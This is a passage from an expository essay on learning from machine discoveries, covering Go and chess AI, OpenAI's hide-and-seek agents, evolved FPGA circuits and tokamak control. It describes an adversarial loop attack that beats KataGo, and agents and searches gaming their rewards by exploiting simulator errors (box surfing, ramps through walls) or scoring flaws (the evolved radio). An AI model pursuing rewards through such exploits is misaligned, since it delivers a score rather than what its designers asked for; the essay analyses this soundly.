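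The post's other main point is that Shin and colleagues, in earlier work, found no improvement after move 60. A game played to the end lasts about 240 moves, and the author thinks most of the important decisions come after move 60, when the corners have begun to interact and memory no longer helps. If professionals had absorbed the programs' judgement, they should be playing better in that part of the game too.

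This is a serious objection to the idea that players now think better, but it doesn't prove that they only copy. A player still has to choose the corner sequence that suits the rest of the board, and the author counts five to ten real decisions in a typical opening. The tests cannot distinguish better decisions of this kind from more memorised moves. The measure could also miss some improvement late in the game, because win rates hardly change once one side is far ahead.

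Nuñez (2026) is more pessimistic in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*. Nuñez, who began teaching at an online Go school in 2020, estimates that half the students used a program during at least one practice game and one in ten did so habitually, even though no prizes or ratings were at stake. Those students often said they were still making their own decisions and improving. Nuñez compares them to mathematics students who can follow every step of a proof but are lost when they have to think for themselves in an exam. A move can seem natural once a program has recommended it, but agreeing with it may not make a player any better at finding the next one.

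The essay relies on anecdotes, as Nuñez acknowledges, and students who cheat are a poor guide to professionals. But Nuñez thinks players who only review their games with a program afterwards can fool themselves in the same way. Finding out whether they do would require a test on unfamiliar positions.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that humans did not have. The network turns each position into thousands of numbers, called activations, which it uses to recommend a move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) had already recovered many human chess concepts from these activations, even though AlphaZero had never trained on a human game.

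They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one of them 75 Elo points stronger, preferred different moves. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen and several worse lines that it had rejected. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the activations on the chosen line and z⁻ for those on a rejected line. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose there were only three activations, with values of 4, 2 and 7 on the chosen line and 4, 5 and 3 on the rejected one. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 would give 7 for the chosen line and 3 for the other. The researchers favoured lists that were mostly zeros, so that each one captured as little as possible beyond the difference they wanted. Each list was a candidate concept, something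 that the chosen plan had more of than its alternatives. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Many of the candidates applied to only one position or represented ideas people already had. To find the teachable ones, the team collected other positions that fitted each candidate's weights and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero. Before training, this student had chosen the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of those positions. After training, the team tested it on new positions of the same kind. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

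To filter for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human positions. A concept passed if the researchers could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from an equal number of directions in human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts left after the earlier filter, and fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates survived both. The concepts that passed are more typical of AlphaZero's games than of the human games in the sample, but a human may still have had the same ideas before, and many of the concepts combine familiar themes in unusual ways.

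The four students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each first tried a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. One grandmaster's score rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, another's from 4 to 7, a third's from 3 to 5, and the fourth's from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did not change on three and got worse on two.

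The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3. With the larger error, the gain would probably still be statistically significant, though by much less. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. The researchers trained some of the AI students on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions, so the four grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. A sample of four is enough to show that this kind of learning is plausible, but not how much of it came from the particular concepts.

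In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a sensible square. AlphaZero's solution was to play it to g5 first, let Black chase it away with a pawn move to h6, and then retreat to e3. The detour weakens the pawns that will shelter Black's king. In one continuation, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and still gets the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. This explains the detour's value, because it lets a player predict when the idea will fail. The grandmaster called the detour "clever" and gave further reasons for it.

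It is harder to say what this puzzle has in common with the others based on the same concept. In one of the others, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice next to White's own king. Schut and colleagues loosely describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's, but they admit that this description may not capture it. The grandmaster who studied the concept improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. If the grandmaster did learn it, they learned it from examples without a definition, so their understanding is tacit.

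### A weakness that people could exploit

Go programs turned out to have a weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength, although it was not good at Go in general.

The attacking program's main trick was to let KataGo form a closed loop of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surround the loop from outside. A loop can be captured like any other group, but KataGo kept rating it as safe until it was too late to save. One conjecture is that the network evaluates a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours, and that this goes wrong when the stones form a loop.

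People could learn the trick by studying the games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions. Now humans are making a comeback* reports that he also beat Leela Zero, another top program, the same way.

KataGo's developers responded by adding hand-made loop positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with new versions of the loop. A commenter on Nuñez's essay who looked into the later research similarly concluded that developers can fix individual attacks but researchers can still find new ones.

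KataGo judges ordinary positions better than any human, so it seems to understand something about Go. But a beginner who knows the capture rule can apply it to a loop of stones they have never seen, and KataGo could not do this reliably. A person who has seen the trick once can also watch for it in other shapes, while KataGo still lost to new versions after extra training. Its skill resembles tacit understanding, with gaps in positions that rarely came up in its training games. Human players also had a gap when they ruled out shoulder hits on the fifth line, but theirs was easier to fix.

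### What players can put into words

The loop attack is also one of the best-explained machine discoveries in Go. A program found it, and people learned to use it against other programs. The bishop's detour to g5 is similarly well explained, because its purpose becomes clear within a few moves and depends on whether there is a pawn on h6, which a player can check.

Players have much less to explain why a move works when its value depends on the whole board, as with move 37 and many of the new openings. They have thousands of examples with win rates, from which they have learned a mixture of memorised sequences and better instincts. The Go statistics cannot separate the two, but the lack of measured improvement after move 60 suggests that much of this learning is memorisation. Most of what players have learned from the programs is therefore tacit at best, and full explanations are mainly available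 for ideas whose benefits appear within a few moves.

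## Hide-and-seek in simulated physics

Unlike Go programs, agents that learn in simulated physics face a simulation-to-reality gap. The best-known example of what such agents can come up with is from 2019, when the AI company OpenAI trained agents on hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek.

### The game

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls that changed position from game to game. The arena existed only in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each agent was a round body that moved by applying a force to itself. It could also turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it.

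Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. On every later step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team was rewarded for touching a box or a ramp. The teams learned by playing each other, so whenever one found a good strategy, the other had a new problem to solve.

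Agents also lost 10 points for going outside an 18-metre square. Dharna and colleagues explain that the arena originally had no edge, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards behind it forever. This strategy broke no law of physics and would work in an endless field, but it ruined the game, so the researchers added outer walls and the penalty.

### Six strategies

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build a shelter by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in. Within 10 million more games, the hiders were using the first 96 steps of each game to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

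The researchers expected progress to end at this point. But after a total of 380 million games, seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter, which the team named "box surfing". By 458 million games, the hiders had learned to lock all the boxes before building, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Baker told the magazine that box surfing surprised the team. OpenAI wrote in its post about the project that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

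Shelters and ramps are familiar even to children, so they were interesting here because the agents found them without a hint. Box surfing was new to the people who built the game, but they could explain it once they looked at how the agents moved.

In a variant of the game, the seekers scored by collecting food, which the hiders had to protect. The hiders used the opening phase, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Trapping the seekers doesn't depend on strange physics, and people could do the same with real boxes if their opponents stood still.

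### Riding a box and pushing a ramp through a wall

Box surfing worked because agents could apply force to themselves without touching the ground. Grabbing an object tied the agent to it, so when an agent stood on a box, grabbed it and moved, the box moved too.

A real person standing on a box could not glide across a room by pushing against it. Suppose someone who weighs 70 kilograms stands on a 30-kilogram box and pushes themselves forward with a force of 100 newtons. They have only the box to push against, so they push it backwards with 100 newtons, and the two forces cancel for the pair. In the simulation, the forward force came with no backward force on anything, so 100 newtons would accelerate the pair, with its combined mass of 100 kilograms, by 1 metre per second every second, ignoring friction. A real person might jerk a light box along a little, with the help of friction from the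 floor. A drone tied to the box could pull it across the room, because its propellers push against the air.

Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but the cause may be the design of the agents' bodies. The designers gave the agents a means of moving that no walking animal or wheeled robot has, so MuJoCo could have calculated every movement correctly and still allowed surfing.

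The hiders' trick with the ramps exploited a flaw in the simulator. They learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. A real wall would stop the ramp or break. OpenAI, as quoted by Dharna and colleagues, says only that the hiders abused MuJoCo's "contact physics". A likely cause is that such simulators move objects in small time steps, which can leave one object slightly inside another. The simulator then pushes them apart, and in a corner it may push the ramp out on the wrong side. According to Packt Hub, the seekers also learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

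Quanta Magazine introduced its article by suggesting that the agents' strategies could transfer to the real world. The shelters might transfer, but box surfing and the vanishing ramps could not.

Even within the simulation, the agents' skills transferred poorly. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. On three, agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than agents starting from scratch. But they were slightly slower at learning to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. The researchers think the networks had stored the skill in a form too entangled with everything else to reuse easily.

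### The same game with a pretrained agent

In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model already trained on a vast amount of text and images, play the game with one hider and one seeker. The 2019 agents received the positions and speeds of the objects they could see, but these agents saw only computer-generated images from their own point of view. They acted by writing short programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed what had happened and wrote notes for the next round.

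The hiders were building shelters by round 4 (at most 20 games), and the seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). In 2019 the same steps took about 25 million and 100 million games. Chi and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as a direct ratio of learning efficiency. The 2019 agents began with random networks and had to learn what happens when one object pushes another, whereas GPT-6 Astra started with knowledge of objects and tools and had to learn to use it in this world. Chi and colleagues are less careful in the abstract, where they contrast 4 rounds with millions and call the difference a substantial gain in learning efficiency.

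A model trained on the internet has seen many examples of ramps and barricades, and its training data may well include accounts of the 2019 experiment. The model's success is therefore weaker evidence of discovery than the same strategy from an agent that had never encountered a ramp. It does show how quickly the model can put a known idea into practice, which is useful. One seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer and tried again.

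### A humanoid that stopped using its feet

Researchers often test learning methods on a simulated humanoid that has to move forward as fast as possible. They usually end a trial when its torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and helps the humanoid learn. If it walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the floor, the poor score for the thrashing would count against the earlier good steps.

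*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding many different gaits, not just the fastest one. The method sorts policies into a grid by how much of the time each foot touches the ground, and searches for the fastest policy for each square. One jumping gait went into the square for 30 percent contact with the left foot and 22 percent with the right. The square for no contact with either foot looked impossible to fill, because a walking robot has to put its feet down.

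The team told Dharna and colleagues that, without the height limit, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to propel itself on its hips. It kept its torso and hands in the air, and its feet almost never touched the ground. An earlier search found a similar solution for a six-legged robot, which turned upside down.

The hip gait is easy to understand and not obviously impossible, since people can shuffle along a floor sitting down. Whether a real humanoid could move this way at speed depends on how its hips grip and slide, how strong its motors are, and whether its casing survives. A simulation built for walking has had little testing on any of these.

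### Why a search finds the mistakes

A search keeps high-scoring solutions whether the score comes from a good idea or from an error in the simulator, because it cannot distinguish the two. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the result the simulation optimization bias and show that it appears even when the simulator's errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it.

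Suppose ten policies would each earn 5 points in reality, and the simulator rates each one either 1 point too high or 1 point too low, with equal chance. The average rating is correct. But the search picks the policy with the highest rating, and the chance that at least one of the ten has a rating of 6 is 1,023 in 1,024. The engineers will almost certainly expect 6 points and get 5. In Muratore and colleagues' notation, the bias is

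E[max Ĵ(θ)] − max E[J(θ)] ≥ 0

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers. Ĵ is the policy's average score in the simulated worlds used for training, and J is its score over the whole range of worlds that the real one might resemble. E means the average over the possible choices of training worlds. In the example, the first term is almost 6 and the second is 5.

A longer search can make the problem worse because it has more chances to find a rare but very large error in the simulator. If one policy in a million gets a ramp through a wall, people testing the simulator by hand will probably never see it happen, but agents that play 380 million games may. Muratore and colleagues point out that a policy that relies on such errors can damage a real robot.

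The errors are also most likely to survive in parts of the simulation that nobody has checked. Engineers compare a simulated robot with a real one while it walks or picks things up, and correct the differences they find. They have less reason to check what happens when it slides on its hips. A solution that no expert would have considered therefore often relies on the least trustworthy part of the simulation. People may have overlooked it, or it may be physically impossible. Until someone tries it on a real machine, it is only weak evidence of a physical discovery.

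### Varying the simulator

Engineers can improve a policy's chances before that trial by training it in many slightly different simulators, a method called domain randomization. At the start of each practice run, the program picks new values for quantities such as mass, friction and delay. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the method, describes it as a way to keep a learner from fitting too closely to any one simulator.

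Suppose the mug robot can either flick the mug towards the sink or guide it there with its hand. If friction is always the same in the simulation, a flick of exactly the right strength always works and earns 10 points, while guiding the mug is slower and earns 6. The robot learns to flick. The real counter will have slightly different friction, so the mug will stop short or fly past the sink. Now suppose the robot trains on five simulated counters with different friction. The same flick earns 10 points on one and loses 10 on each of the other four, for an average of −6. Guiding the mug still earns 6, so the robot learns to guide it, which is much more likely to work in the kitchen.

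Muratore and colleagues added a test for when to stop training. It compares the policy with others trained specifically for a new set of simulated worlds. If those policies do much better, the original still depends too heavily on the worlds it was trained in. They tried the method on two real devices, a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole, and the policies worked without any training on the devices.

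*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the policy's total shortfall against the best policy for the real world grows more slowly than the length of the task, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero on long tasks. The proof requires either a finite number of simulated worlds or worlds that vary smoothly, and it assumes that the real world is one of them.

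That assumption fails for box surfing. Baker and colleagues varied the walls, boxes and starting positions from game to game, which helped the agents discover more strategies. In tests without walls, the agents reached only two to four of the six stages. But in every version of the arena, an agent could move itself without pushing against anything, so surfing always worked. Varying the friction as well would not have changed this. To prevent surfing, the designers would have had to notice that the backward force was missing and add it.

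Domain randomization has nevertheless worked on difficult hardware. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes how OpenAI used it to train a robotic hand to turn objects in its fingers and later to handle a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI trained the hide-and-seek agents with the same algorithms and infrastructure as an earlier version of that hand.

He and Xu also describe its limits. Simulators model touch poorly because contact forces change very quickly and depend on tiny surface details that the robot's digital description leaves out. In 2018, researchers who wanted a four-legged robot to walk found that varying the simulated physics was not enough. They first had to model its motors more accurately, then vary only what they were still unsure about.

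## Circuits evolved on real hardware

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes an evolutionary search that tested every candidate as a physical circuit on a chip. Because the search used no simulator, it could not exploit a simulator's mistakes. Thompson and a colleague later explained much of how the resulting circuit works, although people still cite it as a working device that nobody understands.

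### Telling two tones apart

Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit an engineer can change by loading new settings into its memory. His chip had a 64 × 64 grid of cells. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, combine them with a simple logical operation such as AND or OR, and pass the result on. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 ones and zeros determined what those 100 cells did and how they were connected. No string could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

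The circuit received a tone of either 1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second (1 or 10 kilohertz). It had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the signal against a clock or filter it with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson supplied none of these, and many people thought the task was impossible. A cell reacts in less than 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, more than 200,000 times as long.

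The search started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, five of each kind, and measured the circuit's average output during each tone. Leaving out some scaling, the score was

|average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz|

A circuit stuck at 5 volts scores 0, one that averages 4 volts for one tone and 1 volt for the other scores 3, and a perfect circuit scores 5. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parents, and was more likely to choose parents with high scores. It usually mixed the strings of two parents, and it then made an average of 2.7 random changes to each new string.

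In earlier experiments, Thompson had scored circuits only on whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a 1 from a 0. Those experiments failed because small improvements did not raise the score. A circuit that simply passed its input to its output also scored a few points because of quirks in the measuring equipment, and the search got stuck on it. Thompson weighted the two averages so that this useless circuit scored zero.

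The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations the best circuit was mostly copying its input, and by generation 1,100 its output was almost steady for the slower tone. Later circuits worked differently, with output waveforms that Thompson said "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks because each trial lasted about five seconds.

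### Cells connected to nothing

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that fixed a random cell's output at 0 or 1, tested the circuit, and kept the change if it did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary. Several of them had no wired path to the circuit's output. One cell's output was connected to nothing, yet holding it constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells were affecting their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

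The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range that had occurred in the laboratory during the search. Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the windows on a breezy evening. Outside that range, the output's switching frequency changed enough to cause errors. When he loaded the same string into a different part of the same chip, the score fell by about 7 percent, but another 100 generations of search restored it. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

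### How much the later analysis explained

By 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, had analysed the circuit in some detail. Popular accounts tend to leave this out. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, for example, says that no one had any idea how the circuit worked.

They found that the output changed only when the input dropped from high to low. A single high pulse was enough to set the output correctly, so the circuit was somehow measuring how long the pulse lasted. Each pulse lasts 500 millionths of a second for the slower tone and 50 millionths for the faster one.

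This was odd, because the circuit was inactive during the pulse. An AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is. When the circuit's input went high, gates like this fixed one another's outputs in a cascade, and within 20 billionths of a second every loop that could keep a signal circulating had been cut or had settled. Thompson and Layzell checked this by measuring the chip's power use, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed signals from inside the loops to an outside pin and saw no activity. Finally, they built a small detector on the chip for pulses too short to show up outside, and it found none. Yet the output was correct within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended.

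The record of the search provided a clue. The first ancestor to respond to frequency began to oscillate after each pulse, at one of two speeds depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower speed. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

In the finished circuit, one group of cells also starts to oscillate when the pulse ends, and its first few swings depend on the pulse's length. Other cells turn that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this second stage well enough to simulate it. This stage depends heavily on small delays in the wires between the two groups, and the mysterious unconnected cells all sit on or beside those wires. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells.

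The researchers could not find out what preserves information about the pulse's length while the circuit is inactive. They ruled out hidden activity, the chip heating itself, and gates hovering between 0 and 1. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away in a part of the chip that wasn't designed to store it. Neither a simulation of the whole circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips worked, so the unknown effect is specific to that type of FPGA.

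This partial explanation is enough to predict some failures, such as errors in a hot or cold room, and to rule out others. Because every pulse resets the loops, the circuit is very unlikely to run well for months and then drift into some new behaviour. But nobody can use the timing trick elsewhere without knowing what it is. People understand how Thompson's circuit computes, except for one step, although Sekanina (2005), in a thesis on evolved computing systems, writes that people generally do not understand how and why such systems compute.

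More work might have explained that step, but the chip's maker, Xilinx, soon stopped producing it. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) explains that the chip was unusual because Xilinx had published exactly what each bit of its settings did. Manufacturers later kept this secret, and research of this kind largely stopped until hobbyists and researchers worked out the settings format of a cheap modern FPGA. *Evolving hardware by direct bitstream manipulation of a modern FPGA* (Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan, 2022) reports using that FPGA to evolve a new tone discriminator. So Thompson's result was not unique to one discontinued product, and anyone who wants to study such a circuit can now buy the hardware.

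### An oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes another of Layzell's experiments, which produced the evolved radio. He wanted a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Lower frequencies need larger capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell gave the search ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them, but no capacitors.

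Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In early trials Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore added points for any strong output, even if it was just noise. The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, k is a constant, f is its average frequency and f_target is 25 kilohertz. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, taken over 2 milliseconds. Leaving out a and k, a steady 25 kilohertz earns 25 and a steady 20 kilohertz earns 20. An output that wanders between 20 and 30 but averages 25 earns only about 17.

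Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, their outputs were weak and their frequencies unstable. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The signals stayed steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

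The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the radio's aerial. They led to an open switch that let almost no current through, which allowed the faint signals to register. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and fell if that person was electrically grounded. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird as saying that there was probably "one sudden key mutation" that let a circuit pick up radio signals. After that, the usual selection of higher-scoring circuits would have been enough.

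Layzell had foreseen a simpler version of the problem, interference from mains electricity, but not interference from the computers. British mains electricity alternates at 50 hertz and can leak into a circuit as hum, so frequencies of 60 hertz or less earned no credit in the scoring.

The real oscillators are harder to explain than the radio. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 percent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance Bird and Layzell expected did not oscillate. They think the programmable switches play an important part, but they could measure only the switches' connections, not the circuitry inside. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading them made them work again, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.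 This suggests they depended on charge left behind during loading. In earlier experiments, circuits had stopped working when Layzell disconnected the oscilloscope he was observing them with, because they relied on a tiny current flowing through it to ground.

### Physics that nobody modelled

Thompson points out that designing his circuit on paper would require equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon. Engineers avoid this by dividing a circuit into parts, limiting how the parts can affect one another, and treating each part as a simple unit in a larger design. In digital design, for example, signals may travel around a loop only at set moments, so that each gate has time to settle at 0 or 1. An evolutionary search on hardware needs none of these rules. It loads a string, measures the output and keeps the string if the score is good. All the physics of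 the chip and the room contributes to that measurement, including effects nobody has thought of.

Bird and Layzell argue that a search in simulation cannot in practice produce a new kind of sensor, because a programmer must first specify how each stimulus affects the circuit. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, which they wrote with colleagues, compares such a search to forming new words from a fixed alphabet, and the evolved radio to adding a letter. The only earlier example they know of is from 1958, when the British cybernetician Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of iron solution. Metal threads grew between the electrodes, and Pask supplied more current when the dish responded as he wanted. In about half a day, the dish could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one.

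The limit on simulations is practical. Layzell easily simulated the effect by representing the oscilloscope as a resistor, and the circuit worked, but he had to learn about the effect from the hardware first.

The rules that make circuits easy to understand also make them reliable. A digital gate treats any voltage near 5 volts as a 1, so small differences between chips disappear at each step. Whitley and colleagues connected the cells of their modern FPGA in a ring by hand and loaded the same design onto four chips. The signal went round between 9.37 and 9.91 million times a second, depending on the chip. An ordinary digital design leaves enough time for the slowest chip, but a circuit that uses such delays as its clock will run differently on each one. Whitley and colleagues also evolved an oscillator on one chip and moved it to three others. It gave no output on two and the wrong frequency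 on the third.

Search on hardware thus removes the simulation-to-reality gap, but the resulting circuit may not work outside the conditions in which it was tested. The search does not penalize a circuit for depending on a particular chip, room or soldering iron if these stay the same throughout testing. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. He later built a test rig for this, called the "Evolvatron". It applies the idea behind domain randomization, but with real rather than simulated variation. Bird and colleagues note that tighter constraints may also exclude the unusual effects that make this kind of search interesting.

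### Discovery, reward hacking or both

The evolved radio is reward hacking by the usual definition, because Layzell wanted an oscillator and the search got a high score with a receiver instead. It is also a modest discovery. Radio was a century old, so in Boden's terms the result was new to the search but not historically new. The experimenters did learn that their board could act as a receiver. If Layzell had asked for a device that detects nearby computers, the same circuit would have been a success. The circuit illustrates Dharna and colleagues' general point that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits.

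Whitley and colleagues' oscillator is closer to a plain hack of the scoring method. They scored circuits by counting pulses for one second, and the winner earned a perfect score by producing about the right number at irregular intervals. It did not keep time, and nobody learned a new use for the chip from it.

Thompson wanted the search to use whatever the silicon could do, and the tone discriminator performed the task he had set, so it is not a hack. Its dependence on one chip and a narrow range of temperatures is a limitation, but he had not yet asked for anything more robust. He thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit took up much less silicon than a human design would, though he admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong. If he was right, the search found a more efficient way to use the chip than engineers had, through an effect that the chip's makers did not know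 it had.

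## Controlling plasma in a fusion reactor

Bad commands can damage a fusion reactor, which was not a risk with Thompson's chip. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a reactor, and they trained the policy in a simulator before running it on the machine. The policy worked, but an early version controlled the plasma in a way that the physicists had not expected and did not want repeated.

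### How a tokamak holds its plasma

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, such as those of hydrogen, and releases energy. It needs a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms break up into charged particles. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) describes a tokamak as a doughnut-shaped vacuum surrounded by magnetic coils. Some coils make a field that runs the long way around the doughnut. An electric current in the plasma adds a second field, and the combined field lines spiral around the doughnut and confine the particles. Other coils adjust the plasma's position and shape. If the plasma touches the wall, it loses heat and can damage the vessel.

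Physicists often want a plasma that is taller than it is wide, because it holds its heat better. But a tall plasma is unstable. If it drifts slightly up or down, the magnetic forces push it further in that direction, and the displacement grows exponentially until a coil pushes the plasma back. On EXL-50U, a tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN, 95 of 251 recent discharges (single runs of the machine) had a disruption, a sudden loss of control of the plasma. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, attribute 77 percent of these disruptions to vertical movement.

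Tracey (2023), in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a talk for the DeepMind and Lausanne team, lists the steps in building a conventional controller. Engineers decide which combination of coils will control each quantity, such as the plasma's height or its total current. They calculate in advance the coil currents that should produce the plasma they want. They then add a feedback controller for each quantity and tune it. Most of these are PID controllers (short for proportional, integral, derivative), which calculate

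voltage = K₁ × error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change of the error

Suppose the plasma is 2 centimetres too low, the accumulated error is 3, and the error is growing by 1 centimetre per millisecond. With made-up values of 10, 1 and 5 for the three constants, the controller applies 20 + 3 + 5 = 28 volts. An engineer who raises K₁ knows that the controller will respond more strongly to the same error.

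Controlling the shape is harder because no sensor measures the plasma's edge directly. Many times a second, a computer has to estimate the edge by finding the plasma configuration that best fits the magnetic measurements around the vessel. Engineers must redesign much of the control system whenever physicists want a new shape.

### Learning in a simulator

The Lausanne machine, TCV, has a vessel 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. Martin Riedmiller, who led the DeepMind team, told the podcast TalkRL in 2023 that an experiment there lasts one or two seconds. The team might get a few tries in a day and then wait a week for more. That was too little time for the AI to learn by trial and error on the machine itself.

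Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the whole set of controllers with one neural network. It received 92 magnetic and electrical measurements along with the targets, and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The simulator calculated the currents in the coils and the vessel, and found the plasma shape that satisfied

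J × B = ∇p

where J is the density of the current in the plasma, B is the magnetic field and ∇p is the change in pressure from place to place. The equation says that the magnetic force on each bit of plasma balances the push from the pressure around it.

The reward scored each goal, such as matching the target current or outline, between 0 and 1 and then combined the scores. One way to combine them was a geometric mean, which for two goals is the square root of the product of their scores. With this method, the same improvement raised the reward most when it was made to the lowest score. For example, if one goal scores 0.9 and the other 0.4, the result is 0.60. Raising the lower score by 0.1 brings the result to 0.67, while raising the higher one by 0.1 brings it only to 0.63.

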